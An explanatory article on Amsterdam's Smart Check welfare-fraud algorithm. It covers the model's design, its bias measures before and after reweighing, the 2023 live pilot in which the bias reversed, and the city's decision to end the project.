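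Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much assistance has to repay it (Trouw, *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer*, 2025). Officials had reason to be careful because the national government had earlier used an algorithm that helped it wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

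Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a contribution from each feature, so anyone can plot how an applicant's assets, for example, affect the score. The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further checks. Staff then used a checklist based on the three features that had mattered most.

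The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in this data. The city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation, and more than half of the training cases had that label, although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare.

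#### Bias before and after reweighing

In Smart Check, a "positive" is a person the model flags, so a false positive is someone the city investigates without cause. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
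| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Dutch applicants were worse off on the second measure, and non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the other three. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That aim is defensible, but the third measure makes the problem look smaller than the fourth does. On the third, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. On the fourth, which counts only people who had done nothing wrong, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. The two differ because, according to the labels, only 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 53% of Dutch applicants. If caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants as needing investigation, the third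 measure would understate the resulting harm.

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do, and found that caseworkers tended to err in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

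To correct the model, the city gave less weight in the training data to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and to Western applicants whose cases had not, and more weight to the rest. The corrected model wrongly flagged applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities at almost the same rate. It also did about 20% better than caseworkers in internal tests. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap on the second measure had grown, as had a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city hadn't looked for.

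The theorems described earlier don't show that narrowing one gap must always widen another, and a more accurate model could narrow several. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in calling such side effects mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often they need investigating.

#### The live pilot

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, had persuaded the city to drop features such as age. But in March 2022 it asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that reweighing by nationality might leave women with a migration background worse off than the averages indicated.

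Amsterdam went ahead with the pilot in 2023. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city told residents that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that a person would make every final decision. The pilot ran from April to August according to the city's project page on Openresearch.amsterdam, but from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them.

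| Who was wrongly flagged more often | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighing, in tests | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |
| By citizenship | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | About equal | Dutch |
| By parenthood | Not reported | Full-time parents | Full-time parents, by more | Parents |

The bias had reversed, and Lighthouse Reports could not determine why. Chance may partly explain it. The following calculation, which is not in the reporting, assumes that half the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged, or 14.2% and 11.6%. The gap is 2.5 points and the margin of error is 3.3, so a model that treated men and women alike could easily have produced it. This is consistent with the city's account, which calls the bias analysis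 inconclusive.

The accounts also conflict on whether the model worked. The city said it seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would turn up a problem hardly changed. The reporters had counts of right and wrong flags for each group, which makes their version easier to check. But the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the model with the caseworkers on the same applications.

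The mismatch between the training data and real applicants probably explains the extra investigations. If a model learns from data in which half the cases deserve investigation, but only a share $\pi$ of real ones do, its scores are too high. Provided that deserving and undeserving cases otherwise look the same in both, the correction is

$$\text{true odds} = \text{model's odds} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

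If $\pi$ were 7%, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of only about 9%, and the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag people with a 56% chance. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low, which it considers easy to fix. Checking the score distribution in the first week would have revealed the problem.

#### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city could not rule out that the model discriminated, and he later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. De Zwart had recommended ending the pilot earlier that month, partly because the city had not shown that it needed the model. The council agreed in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000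 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another twelve months. The statistics partly support him, because four times as many applications would have cut the margin in the calculation above from 3.3 points to about 1.7, enough to tell a 2.5-point gap from chance. No amount of testing would have given certainty, and a city that demands it will have to reject every model and every caseworker. More testing on live applications would also have meant more needless investigations of people who had little say in the matter. The city could instead have gone back to its earlier method, in which experts checked the model's choices without consequences for anyone.

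Because the model was readable, journalists could enter an invented applicant and see how she would score, and the Participation Council could object to specific features. But the city found the bias by counting wrong flags in each group, not by reading the model, which contained no feature for sex or nationality. The published documents do not make clear whether the city told the people it flagged why the model had chosen them.

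Record-keeping also mattered. When the city reran parts of its analysis for the reporters, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighed model differed from those it had published.

Amsterdam's caseworkers have gone back to screening applications by hand, although the city's own analysis found that they wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.
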